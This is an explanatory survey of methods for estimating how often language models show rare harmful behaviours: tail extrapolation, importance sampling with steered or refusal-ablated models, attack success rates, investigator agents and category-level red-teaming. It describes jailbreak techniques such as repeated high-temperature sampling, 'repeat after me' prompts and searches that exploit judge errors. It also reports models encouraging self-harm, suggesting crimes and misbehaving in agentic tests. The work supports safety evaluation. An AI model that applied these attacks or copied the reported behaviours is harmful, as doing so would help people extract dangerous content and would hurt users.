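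3. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back into a probability with Q_p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))).

Q_p(n) is the forecast for the highest p(x) among n prompts. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. In this theory, the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on this plot. They do not prove that this pattern applies, but support the choice with an analogy to how language models improve with more training.

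Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts. The highest p(x) is 10^-6, the tenth highest is 10^-8, and the eight in between lie on the same line, with a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −27.9. Running each prompt once would have less than a 1 in 80,000 chance of showing the behaviour. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.5, so the forecast score is −(11.5 − 27.9)/(−8.0) = −2.05, which corresponds to a p(x) of about 0.04%.

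| Number of prompts | Forecast for the highest p(x) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. They mostly defined p(x) as the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information, because they could calculate this exactly without sampling any replies. This definition leaves out replies that give the same information in other words.

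Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error across all settings was still 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so the 28% of forecasts outside a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The probabilities ranged over tens of orders of magnitude, and some of the largest errors may concern values too small to matter.

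A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Fitting only the highest scores therefore seems worthwhile, even though it discards most of the data.

The highest p(x) is not a behaviour rate. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds a threshold, with an average error of 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about six. A third forecast is closer to r(D). It gives the chance that at least one of n prompts triggers the behaviour when the model answers each once:

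1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ)).

If n prompts are drawn independently from D, the probability that at least one produces the behaviour averages 1 − (1 − r(D))^n. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test prompts to make forecasts for up to 500,000 prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

They also ran a smaller and more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling replies and counting those that contained a key piece of information. In some cases, no test prompt had p(x) above 50% but a later prompt did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases.

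None of these experiments extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would span six, and Jones and colleagues had no way to check a forecast on that scale.

### Why a forecast can be too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that one source of the errors is how the method plots scores. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that about one prompt in 1,000 exceeds. On a logarithmic scale, the highest score is on average rarer than that, which tilts the line and usually makes the forecast too high.

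This happens even when the true tail is straight. If an evaluator fits ten scores and extrapolates a hundredfold, the average forecast matches the worst case among 4.6 times as many prompts as intended. In the example above, this would turn the forecast of 1 in 2,400 into roughly 1 in 600. An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes this overestimate as being in "the safety-favorable direction". The later version warns against relying on it as a safety margin, because its size depends on the test and on the shape of the tail. A real tail may curve, and a straight line overestimates the scores of rarer prompts if they rise more and more slowly, but underestimates them if they rise faster and faster.

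A more dangerous error occurs when the test misses a rare group of prompts that trigger the behaviour much more often than the rest. If the group makes up a share ε of D, the chance that a test of m prompts misses it and N prompts in real use include it is

(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

If a group makes up one in 10,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it, even though 100,000 prompts in use would include about 10 from that group. When the test misses the group, the evaluator fits the line only to the other prompts, and a better fit to those prompts won't help estimate behaviour on the missing group.

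Forecasts on real prompts can be much too low. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word, using prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They tested eleven models and made each forecast from 44 prompts. At the deployment size that gave the worst result for each model, the highest real probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones. However, 44 prompts is a very small test, and choosing the worst deployment size makes the errors look larger.

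With more test prompts, the forecasts were often too high. Forecasts of reply length and of a general toxicity score were too high on average when made from 5,000 prompts. Forecasts of a similar measure of offensive words were too low with 1,000 prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a forecast errs on the safe side without knowing more about the behaviour and the prompts.

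Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to have a more predictable tail. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training changes p(x), so it can make a future model easier to forecast, but it can't improve forecasts for a model that is already released.

### Importance sampling

An evaluator can also draw prompts from a different distribution D′, in which the behaviour is common, and then correct for the change. The correction multiplies each result by the ratio of the prompt's probabilities under the two distributions:

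r(D) = Σ D′(x) · [D(x)/D′(x)] · p(x), summed over all prompts x.

The D′(x) terms cancel, so the sum is the original behaviour rate. This method, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average if D′ includes every prompt that can trigger the behaviour under D. With a good choice of D′, it needs far fewer prompts than ordinary sampling.

ARC's experiments were an early use of importance sampling on language models. ARC estimated how often prompts from a formally specified distribution D would make a model produce one particular token, and importance sampling performed better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal scores. Importance sampling uses D(x), the probability of drawing prompt x from D, to correct its estimate. The formal specification makes this probability available, but nobody knows it for a message from real traffic.

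For rare replies, an evaluator can keep the prompt fixed and draw the replies from a less safe model. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives reply y, let Q(y) be the same probability for the less safe model, and let h(y) be 1 if the judge finds the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate of p(x) from k replies is the average of

h(y) · P(y)/Q(y).

Both models calculate the probabilities of their own replies, so the evaluator can work out the weights exactly.

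For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply one time in 10,000 and the less safe model does so half the time. Among 500 replies from the less safe model, about 250 will be harmful, and their average weight will be about 0.0002. Adding up these weights and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. With 500 replies from the original model, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

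Angell and colleagues created less safe models by steering them away from refusing. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity while it writes. If the steered model's replies are too unlike the original's, a few of them can get very large weights and make the estimate unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore mixed the two models, or switched back to the original after the first part of a reply, and searched for the settings that gave the least variable estimates.

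Importance sampling matched ordinary sampling on the 313 harmful requests with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Angell and colleagues report that 500 replies are enough to estimate a p(x) of about 1 in 10,000. Their comparison used 10,000 ordinary replies per request, of which only about one would be harmful at that rate, so the comparison is a weak check on the smallest estimates. On a set of harmless but leading questions, importance sampling was also at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for flattery and invented facts, and it improved accuracy most where the behaviour was rarest.

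Steering requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers rarely have for commercial models. Angell and colleagues also tested only small models that answer without reasoning first, in single-turn conversations. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers another framework for finding and measuring rare replies. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments mainly concern the readability of text from a model trained on short stories.

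### Small changes in wording

An accurate p(x) for one prompt may be a poor guide to p(x) for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4's p(x) for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but its p(x) for one rewording of that request was 19%.

If people used the original and the 25 rewordings equally often, the average p(x) would be at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the original's. Rare replies to the original wording would then contribute almost nothing to the rate. This is an extreme example, because it uses the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, but Angell and colleagues found that rewording often changed p(x) by several orders of magnitude.

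They then combined the two approaches. They split the rewordings at random into two groups and used estimates of p(x) in one group to predict the worst p(x) in the other. The predictions were accurate, but because the split was random, nearly every request probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the results for requests on new topics would be harder.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

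Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report larger savings for rare replies. They used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a less safe version of it with most of its tendency to refuse removed. At each step of a reply, they blended the two models' scores for the next token. The blend is the less safe version when a setting α is 0 and the original when α is 1.

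Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as α increases. Pernice and Aranguri measured the rate at values of α where harmful replies were still common and extended the line to α = 1. For instance, if the blended model complied 10% of the time at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the estimate for the original model would be 0.001%.

The claim of 30 times fewer replies is about how well the method ranks prompts. Pernice and Aranguri started with 200 harmful prompts and kept those that the original model refused 100 times out of 100. They then tried to separate the prompts with at least one harmful reply in 100,000 from those with none. They measured success by the chance that the method ranks a random prompt with a harmful reply above a random prompt without one. The method did as well on this measure as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times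 as many replies. A method can rank prompts well and still overestimate every p(x) tenfold, so the result doesn't show that estimating a rate takes 30 times fewer replies.

The method also beat importance sampling in this test. But Pernice and Aranguri drew the importance samples directly from the less safe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used, so tuned importance sampling might have done better.

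A reader's comment on the post describes how the extrapolation could fail. Suppose the original model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe model often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". The extrapolation would count only "numbskull" and give a rate of one in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million. Importance sampling would count "buffoon" correctly on average, but it has a similar weakness in practice because most samples would contain no such reply.

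### How much a tail estimate depends on D

All these methods leave the choice of D to the evaluator. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and ARC specifies D in advance. The methods that use a less safe model estimate only p(x), so the evaluator still has to decide how to weight the prompts.

Suppose one group of prompts always triggers a behaviour and no other prompt ever does. The group makes up one in a million prompts in one distribution and one in ten thousand in another, and the distributions are otherwise alike.

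| | One in a million | One in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rate | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Chance that a test of 1,000 prompts misses the group | 99.9% | 90% |
| Chance that 100,000 prompts in use include it | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| Expected failures in 10 million prompts | 10 | 1,000 |

The rates differ by a factor of 100, although the distributions differ in only about one prompt in 10,000. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss the group under either distribution. If it does, the evaluator can't tell from the results which distribution the prompts came from. Extrapolation wouldn't help, because a line fitted to the other prompts contains no information about the group.

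An evaluator who searches for failures might find the group and confirm that p(x) is 100% for its prompts. Importance sampling would then multiply this by the group's share of D. If the evaluator doesn't know whether that share is one in a million or one in ten thousand, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 100, however many replies they collect.

A developer who can recognise a group of prompts could count how often it appears in past traffic, without running the model. If the group makes up one in ten thousand prompts, a random sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one member. Logs from a popular product contain far more prompts than that. But the developer can only count groups that somebody has already found, and the count may soon be out of date if attackers learn about the group.

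Checking that test prompts broadly resemble real ones isn't enough to estimate rare behaviours. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by two standard measures of similarity and still have very different extremes. Their proof adds a high-scoring group that makes up only two in N cases, where N is the number of cases in use. As N grows, the group has less effect on the two measures, but it still determines the worst case.

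The ratio bound from the section on neutral distributions gives more protection. If no prompt is more than c times as likely in use as in the test distribution, the evaluator can allow for the difference by forecasting for c times as many prompts. In the earlier example, with c = 100, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 1 in 2,400 to about 1 in 80. This still assumes the line is right, which it won't be if the test missed a group.

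Measured rates also vary widely with D. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models write replies of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computing power. They generated prompts by converting random numbers into 40-token strings, using the numbers that represent tokens inside a chosen language model. Choosing a different model for this step changes D.

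To reach rare cases, they ran up to 1,000 prompts, kept the 10% with the longest replies, and made random changes to those prompts, accepting only changes that kept the replies at least as long. They repeated this until enough replies passed 20,000 tokens. Each round reaches replies about ten times as rare, so they estimated the probability by multiplying the shares kept in each round. In four checks, the estimates agreed with ordinary sampling.

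| Tested model | Rate with prompts based on the tested model | Rate with prompts based on Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

The rate differs by a factor of nearly 60 for Nemotron but hardly changes for Qwen3-14B, perhaps because Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-0.6B share a vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say a new D "changes the quantity being measured", so they don't treat these differences as errors in measuring one underlying failure rate.

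Using the same D for every model does allow a comparison. With prompts based on Qwen3-0.6B, the rate was about 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the two models ran at different levels of reasoning effort. Neither figure predicts how often users will get such long replies, since hardly anyone would send 40 tokens chosen without regard to grammar.

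## Rates on prompts found by searching for failures

An evaluator can search for prompts that make a model misbehave instead of drawing prompts at random. A search tries many prompts, keeps those that work best and often uses them to decide what to try next. The resulting success rate depends on how much effort goes into the search. With enough effort, it approaches the highest p(x) the search can find, which can be far above the average.

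In the worked example from the first section, D is 99% everyday prompts, 0.9% pressure prompts and 0.1% contrived prompts. If a searcher draws some prompts from D, measures p(x) for each and reports the highest value, that value can be at most 60%, the rate on contrived prompts.

| Prompts tried | Reported p(x), on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 60% |

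The model and D are the same in every row. Real searches can reach the highest rates with fewer prompts because they use the results of earlier attempts.

Scores rose similarly in the self-harm test by Skapars and Manino. Keeping the worst of several tries roughly doubled Qwen3.5-4B's average score, and their full search raised it to 100% of the maximum. The scores are a judge's ratings of how strongly the behaviour appeared, so 100% doesn't mean that the model always encourages self-harm. The full search also steers the model's replies, so its results are even less like what users would see. Across four small models and eight behaviours, the full search changed which models looked safest.

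### What an attack success rate estimates

Researchers usually report the results of such searches as attack success rates. An attack is an attempt to make a model comply with a harmful request, for example by rewording it. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the rate is normally the share of goals an attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A researcher may make hundreds of attempts at a single goal, such as getting instructions for building a phishing website.

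On their account, an attack success rate estimates something only relative to three choices:

- a success criterion, which determines which responses count as harmful
- a distribution of goals, from which the tested requests are a sample
- the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and whether the attacker can practise on the tested model or only on a different one.

The researcher also has to decide how to combine several attempts at one goal. If a single attempt at goal g succeeds with probability p_g, attempts are independent and one success is enough, the quantity for k attempts is

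α_k = the average over goals of 1 − (1 − p_g)^k.

With k = 1, this is an ordinary behaviour rate. As k grows, it approaches the share of goals for which p_g is above zero, however small p_g is.

Published lists of goals can be poor samples of harmful requests. Chu and colleagues (2024) wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues consider one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of over 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many of the responses counted as successes may have been appropriate answers to reasonable requests.

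### Counting the best of many responses

Huang and colleagues (2023) reported attack success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one. They concluded that their method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the two figures measure different things.

Huang and colleagues tested their own method by collecting eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the method succeeded if a judge found that response harmful. They tested the established method with one response per request. The 0.89 is therefore close to the probability that at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the 0.31 is the probability that a single response is harmful.

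If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

A 0.56% chance per response would produce a rate of 0.89 if the chance were the same for every request, so the new method could be far weaker per attempt and still give these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that, for a fairer comparison, Huang and colleagues could have taken one response to each of 392 versions of a prompt from the established method, which produces 500 as it runs, and counted the best response.

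Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether the 49 settings themselves mattered. They collected 49 responses to each request under every setting, on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The average success rate for a single response stayed mostly flat at about 20%, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the temperature.

Very different models can have the same average rate of 20%. If a model always complies with a fifth of requests and never with the rest, its rate is 20% for both a single response and the best of 49. If it instead complies with every request 20% of the time, its single-response rate is still 20%, but its best-of-49 rate is above 99.99%. Higher temperatures gave many requests a small chance of success where they previously had almost none, and repeated attempts make success on those requests much more likely.

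Repeating an unmodified request is a strong attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, allowing about 50 attempts per goal, with a baseline that sent each unmodified request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study, the baseline succeeded for 31% of the requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, 83% produced at least one success. The best of the 17 methods reached 88% on this model, and most were below 60%.

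The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable. The model is also old, and many of the requests are fairly harmless. Still, the result suggests that much of the apparent power of some attack methods came from the number of attempts.

### Searches that exploit the judge

A search for failures selects prompts whose replies the judge flags, including replies it flags by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies on ordinary prompts. A search may find mainly the prompts that produce those wrongly flagged replies, and the judge's false positive rate on those prompts could be close to 100%. The correction for judge errors described earlier would fail if it used error rates measured on ordinary prompts.

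In *WeirdChat*, a catalogue of odd model behaviour, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) describe such a case. Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They had people review what the search found, and revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched the human ones.

The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between models. For one attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) reported success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a judge based on fixed rules, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) finds that attack success rates from common open-source testing tools can change significantly when only the judge changes.

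### Training a model to find realistic prompts

Many searches end with gibberish or elaborate tricks that ordinary users would never type. Training a language model, called an investigator, to write the prompts can keep them more natural. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) rewarded an investigator for prompts that made a desired reply likely, for variety, and, to discourage gibberish, for text to which the tested model assigned high probability. Their investigators succeeded on 100% of a set of harmful goals against Llama-3.1 8B and 98% against Llama-3.3 70B, and got models to invent facts 85% of the time.

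These percentages would be far above the behaviour rate even if the prompts were perfectly natural. Li and colleagues show that, with equal weights on the parts of the reward, the ideal investigator writes each prompt in proportion to how probable its text is and how likely it is to produce the desired reply. Applied to a behaviour, this means that prompt x has a probability proportional to D(x) · p(x), where D is the tested model's own distribution over text. The success rate on the investigator's prompts is then

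Σ D(x) · p(x)² / Σ D(x) · p(x).

This is the chance that a prompt which has produced the behaviour once will produce it again. With the D from the worked example, it is 41%, although the behaviour rate is 0.09%.

### The propensity bound

Training an investigator to find rare behaviours is difficult because nearly all its attempts fail, with no indication of which came closest. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, developed the propensity bound to solve this problem. Transluce describes it on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page as a lower bound on how often, and how much, a model's replies meet a criterion. Transluce used it to train investigators against Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found ordinary-looking prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

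Like the importance sampling of replies in the previous section, the method draws replies from a less safe "proposal" model and corrects for the difference. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, give the formula. For prompt x and a reply y from the proposal model, the reward is

λ · S(x, y) + log P(y) − log Q(y).

S is the judge's score, λ sets how much the score counts, and P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the tested model and the proposal model give reply y to prompt x.

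Three steps show what this bounds.

1. By importance sampling, the average of e^(λS) over the tested model's replies equals the average of e^(λS) · P/Q over the proposal model's replies.
2. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality).
3. The logarithm of e^(λS) · P/Q is the reward. The average reward for prompt x, call it B, is therefore at most the logarithm of the average of e^(λS) over the tested model's own replies.

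If S is 1 when a reply shows the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, the average of e^(λS) over the tested model's replies is 1 + p(x) · (e^λ − 1). Rearranging gives

p(x) ≥ (e^B − 1)/(e^λ − 1).

For example, suppose the tested model can show a behaviour in two replies, which have probabilities of 0.9% and 0.1%, so p(x) is 1%. The proposal model gives each reply half the time, so the ratios P/Q are 1.8% and 0.2%. Importance sampling takes their ordinary average, which is exactly 1%. When λ is large, the propensity bound in effect takes their geometric mean, which is 0.6%. The bound would be close to 1% if the proposal model gave the two replies in the same 9 to 1 proportion as the tested model.

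If the proposal model never gives some of the harmful replies, the bound is lower but still holds. With a finite sample, however, B is only an estimate, and any mistakes by the judge affect that estimate.

Each bound applies to p(x) for one prompt. An average over many prompts applies to the distribution of prompts that the investigator writes, which changes throughout training as the investigator learns what works. In her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce acknowledges that these techniques find situations that might bring out a behaviour but don't show how likely those situations are in the real world. A high bound is therefore good evidence that a particular readable prompt is dangerous, but almost no evidence of how often users will run into the problem. To address this, Transluce suggests measuring behaviours on real user data or building realistic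 simulated users.

### Searching for categories of ordinary queries

Users may never send even a readable prompt, and a small change in its wording may remove the effect. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, therefore search for categories of prompts, each defined by a plain description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

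1. They collected 1.4 million public user queries, from WildChat and similar sources, and had a Claude model list ten features of each, such as its topic, tone and format.
2. They trained one small model to produce categories and another to write queries that fit a given category.
3. For each of 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist", they trained a model to score how badly a reply violates it.
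4. To score a category, they generate 16 queries that fit it, send them to the tested model and average the scores of the replies.
5. They search for the highest-scoring category with one of two algorithms. Category-level reinforcement learning trains the category writer to produce categories that score highly. Query-category iteration keeps a pool of the worst replies so far, asks a language model what the queries behind them have in common, and tries variations on the answer.

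The search chooses only the category. The model that writes the queries stays fixed, so the queries should remain typical of what people ask.

Rahn and colleagues compared both algorithms with random sampling of categories, which they liken to "simulating a deployment" in their summary. Each search could send 102,400 queries to the tested model, enough for 6,400 random categories. The table shows the highest category score found for the principle against supporting illegal behaviour. Higher scores mean worse violations.

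| Tested model | Random sampling | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −2.26 | 2.15 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B | −2.73 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |

Both algorithms also beat random sampling for the other principles. The scores have no natural unit, so the table doesn't show what share of the replies broke the rule. The random sampling column doesn't show typical behaviour either, because it gives the best of thousands of categories.

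Rahn and colleagues searched for failures in seven models, including three Claude models, using a filter against queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. When asked for ten "grey market" car businesses, which are unofficial but legal, Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes, such as staging accidents for insurance money. Llama often predicted that AI would rule or eliminate humanity when asked in Chinese for a timeline of the distant future. Claude Sonnet 4 described a childhood in China as its own when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival.

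Unlike a single string, a category is something that a developer can look for in past traffic. If category c makes up a share D(c) of real prompts, and the model fails on a share r_c of the prompts in it, then

r(D) ≥ D(c) · r_c.

If one query in a million is about grey-market car businesses and the model suggests crimes in half of its replies to them, this category alone would produce about 500 failures in a billion queries. Searching for such categories can therefore help estimate the failure rate on real queries, provided the generated queries resemble the real ones in each category.

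But a category can also be too narrow. The category for Claude Opus 4.1 requires a minimalist style, a list format, exactly ten items and short descriptions, as well as the topic. Every extra condition may raise r_c but lowers D(c), and with enough conditions the category shrinks to a single prompt. Scores based on 16 queries are also noisy, so to estimate r_c an evaluator should test the chosen category on new queries, as with scenarios that researchers revise by hand.

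Chowdhury and colleagues do something similar in *WeirdChat*. They searched for odd replies to single prompts in six open models, grouped the successful prompts into more than 1,300 patterns, and then estimated how often each behaviour occurs by sampling many new replies. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others in almost all of them. In one of the milder cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. These rates are not affected by the luck of finding the first example, but averaging them would not measure a model's overall rate, because the catalogue contains only patterns found by successful searches.

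### Existence proofs and worst cases

One response to these problems is to stop treating the results as rates. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise attack success rates that people might compare, but accept that searches are valuable as "existence proofs" of unwanted behaviour. Skapars and Manino argue that an example is more useful to a developer than a probability, because the developer can study its cause and train the model against it.

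As with hand-revised scenarios, this avoids any argument about D. But a developer can't tell from a list of examples which problem to fix first. As searches improve, they will probably find an example of almost any behaviour in almost any model, so finding one will hardly help distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

Others think the worst case is the right thing to measure. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest p(x) because a model that looks safe in a small test may still reveal dangerous information when it receives billions of requests. Schwettmann quotes the safety researcher Richard Cook's principle that operating without failures requires "intimate contact with failure", and takes it to mean that developers must keep measuring how close a system is to failing.

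The case is strongest for hostile users. They can keep trying, so the best of 392 responses is a more relevant measure for them than a single response, as long as they can recognise a useful answer and nobody blocks their accounts. If ten attackers make 50 attempts each, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is over 99%. Among 100 million ordinary messages, the five expected successes would add only 0.000005 percentage points to the behaviour rate. The average rate is therefore the wrong measure if one success could help somebody build a weapon.

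Finding the worst case doesn't require weighting prompts, but the result still depends on what the searcher is allowed to do. Li and colleagues found that some investigators learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the desired reply. If such prompts count, the highest p(x) is close to 100% for many behaviours in any model that follows instructions, which makes it uninformative. Someone has to decide which prompts to exclude, how many attempts to allow and how much the searcher knows.

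A search also gives only a lower limit on the worst case. If it finds nothing, the model may be safe or the searcher may be weak, and a better searcher could still find failures in the same model. An evaluator can make the result easier to interpret by reporting the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, along with the method and the list of goals. A reader could then use the figure for one attempt to think about careless users and the later figures to think about determined ones.

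If a developer finds attacks on an old model, trains a new model to resist them and then runs the same attacks on both, the new model will look much safer. This comparison shows only that the old attacks no longer work. To find out whether the new model is harder to attack, the developer would have to start a new search on each model, with the same effort for both.

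## Measures that depend less on the choice of prompts

An evaluator who can't defend any one prompt distribution D can look for results that hold under many distributions, as some comparisons between models do. Otherwise, the evaluator can publish separate rates for different kinds of prompt, report a range of rates, or measure something other than a rate, such as an underlying trait of the model or the effect of changing a prompt. These approaches all reduce the dependence on D without removing it.

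### When a comparison holds under every distribution

If one model has a lower p(x) than another on every prompt, it has a lower rate under every D. Otherwise, which model has the lower rate can depend on D. For example, if model A misbehaves on 0.01% of everyday prompts and 50% of contrived ones, while model B misbehaves on 0.1% and 10%, A has the lower rate only when fewer than about 0.2% of the prompts are contrived.

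| Share of contrived prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.11% |
| 0.22% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 1.1% |

B's rate is 0.09 percentage points higher on everyday prompts, and A's is 40 points higher on contrived ones. If contrived prompts make up a share c of the mix, the two models are level when

0.09 · (1 − c) = 40 · c,

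which gives c ≈ 0.22%, or about one prompt in 445. Above that share, A has the higher rate.

An evaluator can tell which model misbehaves less by knowing only whether contrived prompts make up more or less than 0.22% of real use, which is easier than estimating either model's rate. If the share is between 0.01% and 0.1%, A's rate could be anything from 0.015% to 0.06%, but it is lower than B's across that whole range.

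Such reversals also occur in real tests. Järviniemi and colleagues studied unsanctioned behaviour by counting how often 23 models misbehaved in each of 11 test environments. In one environment, where the model handles a company's email, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 27% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 71%. In another, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the model counts as misbehaving if it doesn't send the email. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 53% of these runs and Opus 4 in 2%. In a mix of runs from these two environments, Sonnet 4.5 has the higher rate if more than about 46% of the runs come from the second.

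Other rankings are harder to reverse. GPT-5 never misbehaved in ten of the environments, while Gemini 2.5 Pro misbehaved in 8% to 92% of runs, depending on the environment. In the eleventh, which tests whether the model reports an incorrect automated decision, GPT-5 failed in 30% of runs and Gemini in 17%. If the other ten were weighted equally, the eleventh would have to make up more than about 77% of the mix for GPT-5 to have the higher overall rate. Evaluators could publish such a threshold with any comparison, so that readers can judge whether a mix beyond it is plausible.

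No test can establish that a model is better on every prompt. GPT-5's zeros come from several hundred runs in each environment, so its rate in some environments could still be as high as about 1%.

### How stable rankings are in practice

Models sometimes keep the same ranking when a change of prompts shifts their scores considerably. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) asked models to choose between two options with no right answer. When the questions changed from values to matters of taste, such as the name of a café, one score fell from 0.77 to 0.53 for a Claude Haiku model and from 0.34 to 0.03 for a Claude Opus model. Opus scored lower than Haiku on both kinds of question, but two models are too few to support a general rule.

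Models with similar scores easily change places when the prompts change. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under three versions of its prompts. On one measure, a model's rank could differ by up to 10 places between versions. Most of the large changes were in the middle of the ranking, where a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in the score could move a model several places. The best and worst groups of models remained separate.

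The instructions given to an automated judge can also affect how models rank. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording those instructions changed the models' positions in 43.3% of comparisons when the judge checked whether answers were correct. GPT-4o ranged from first to third, but on a set of dialogues, rewording never changed the ranking. Publishing the differences between models with error bars therefore seems better than publishing ranks, which don't show whether two models are nearly tied.

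### Rates by kind of prompt

Suppose prompts divide into kinds, and kind k has a behaviour rate r_k and makes up a share w_k of the prompts. The overall rate is then

r(D) = Σ w_k · r_k, summed over all kinds k.

An evaluator who publishes each r_k lets readers calculate an overall rate using the share of each kind of prompt they expect. A hospital that expects one contrived prompt in 10,000 would calculate a rate of 0.015% for model A and 0.10% for model B. The operator of a public chatbot who expects one in 100 would get 0.51% and 0.20%, and might reasonably choose a different model from the hospital.

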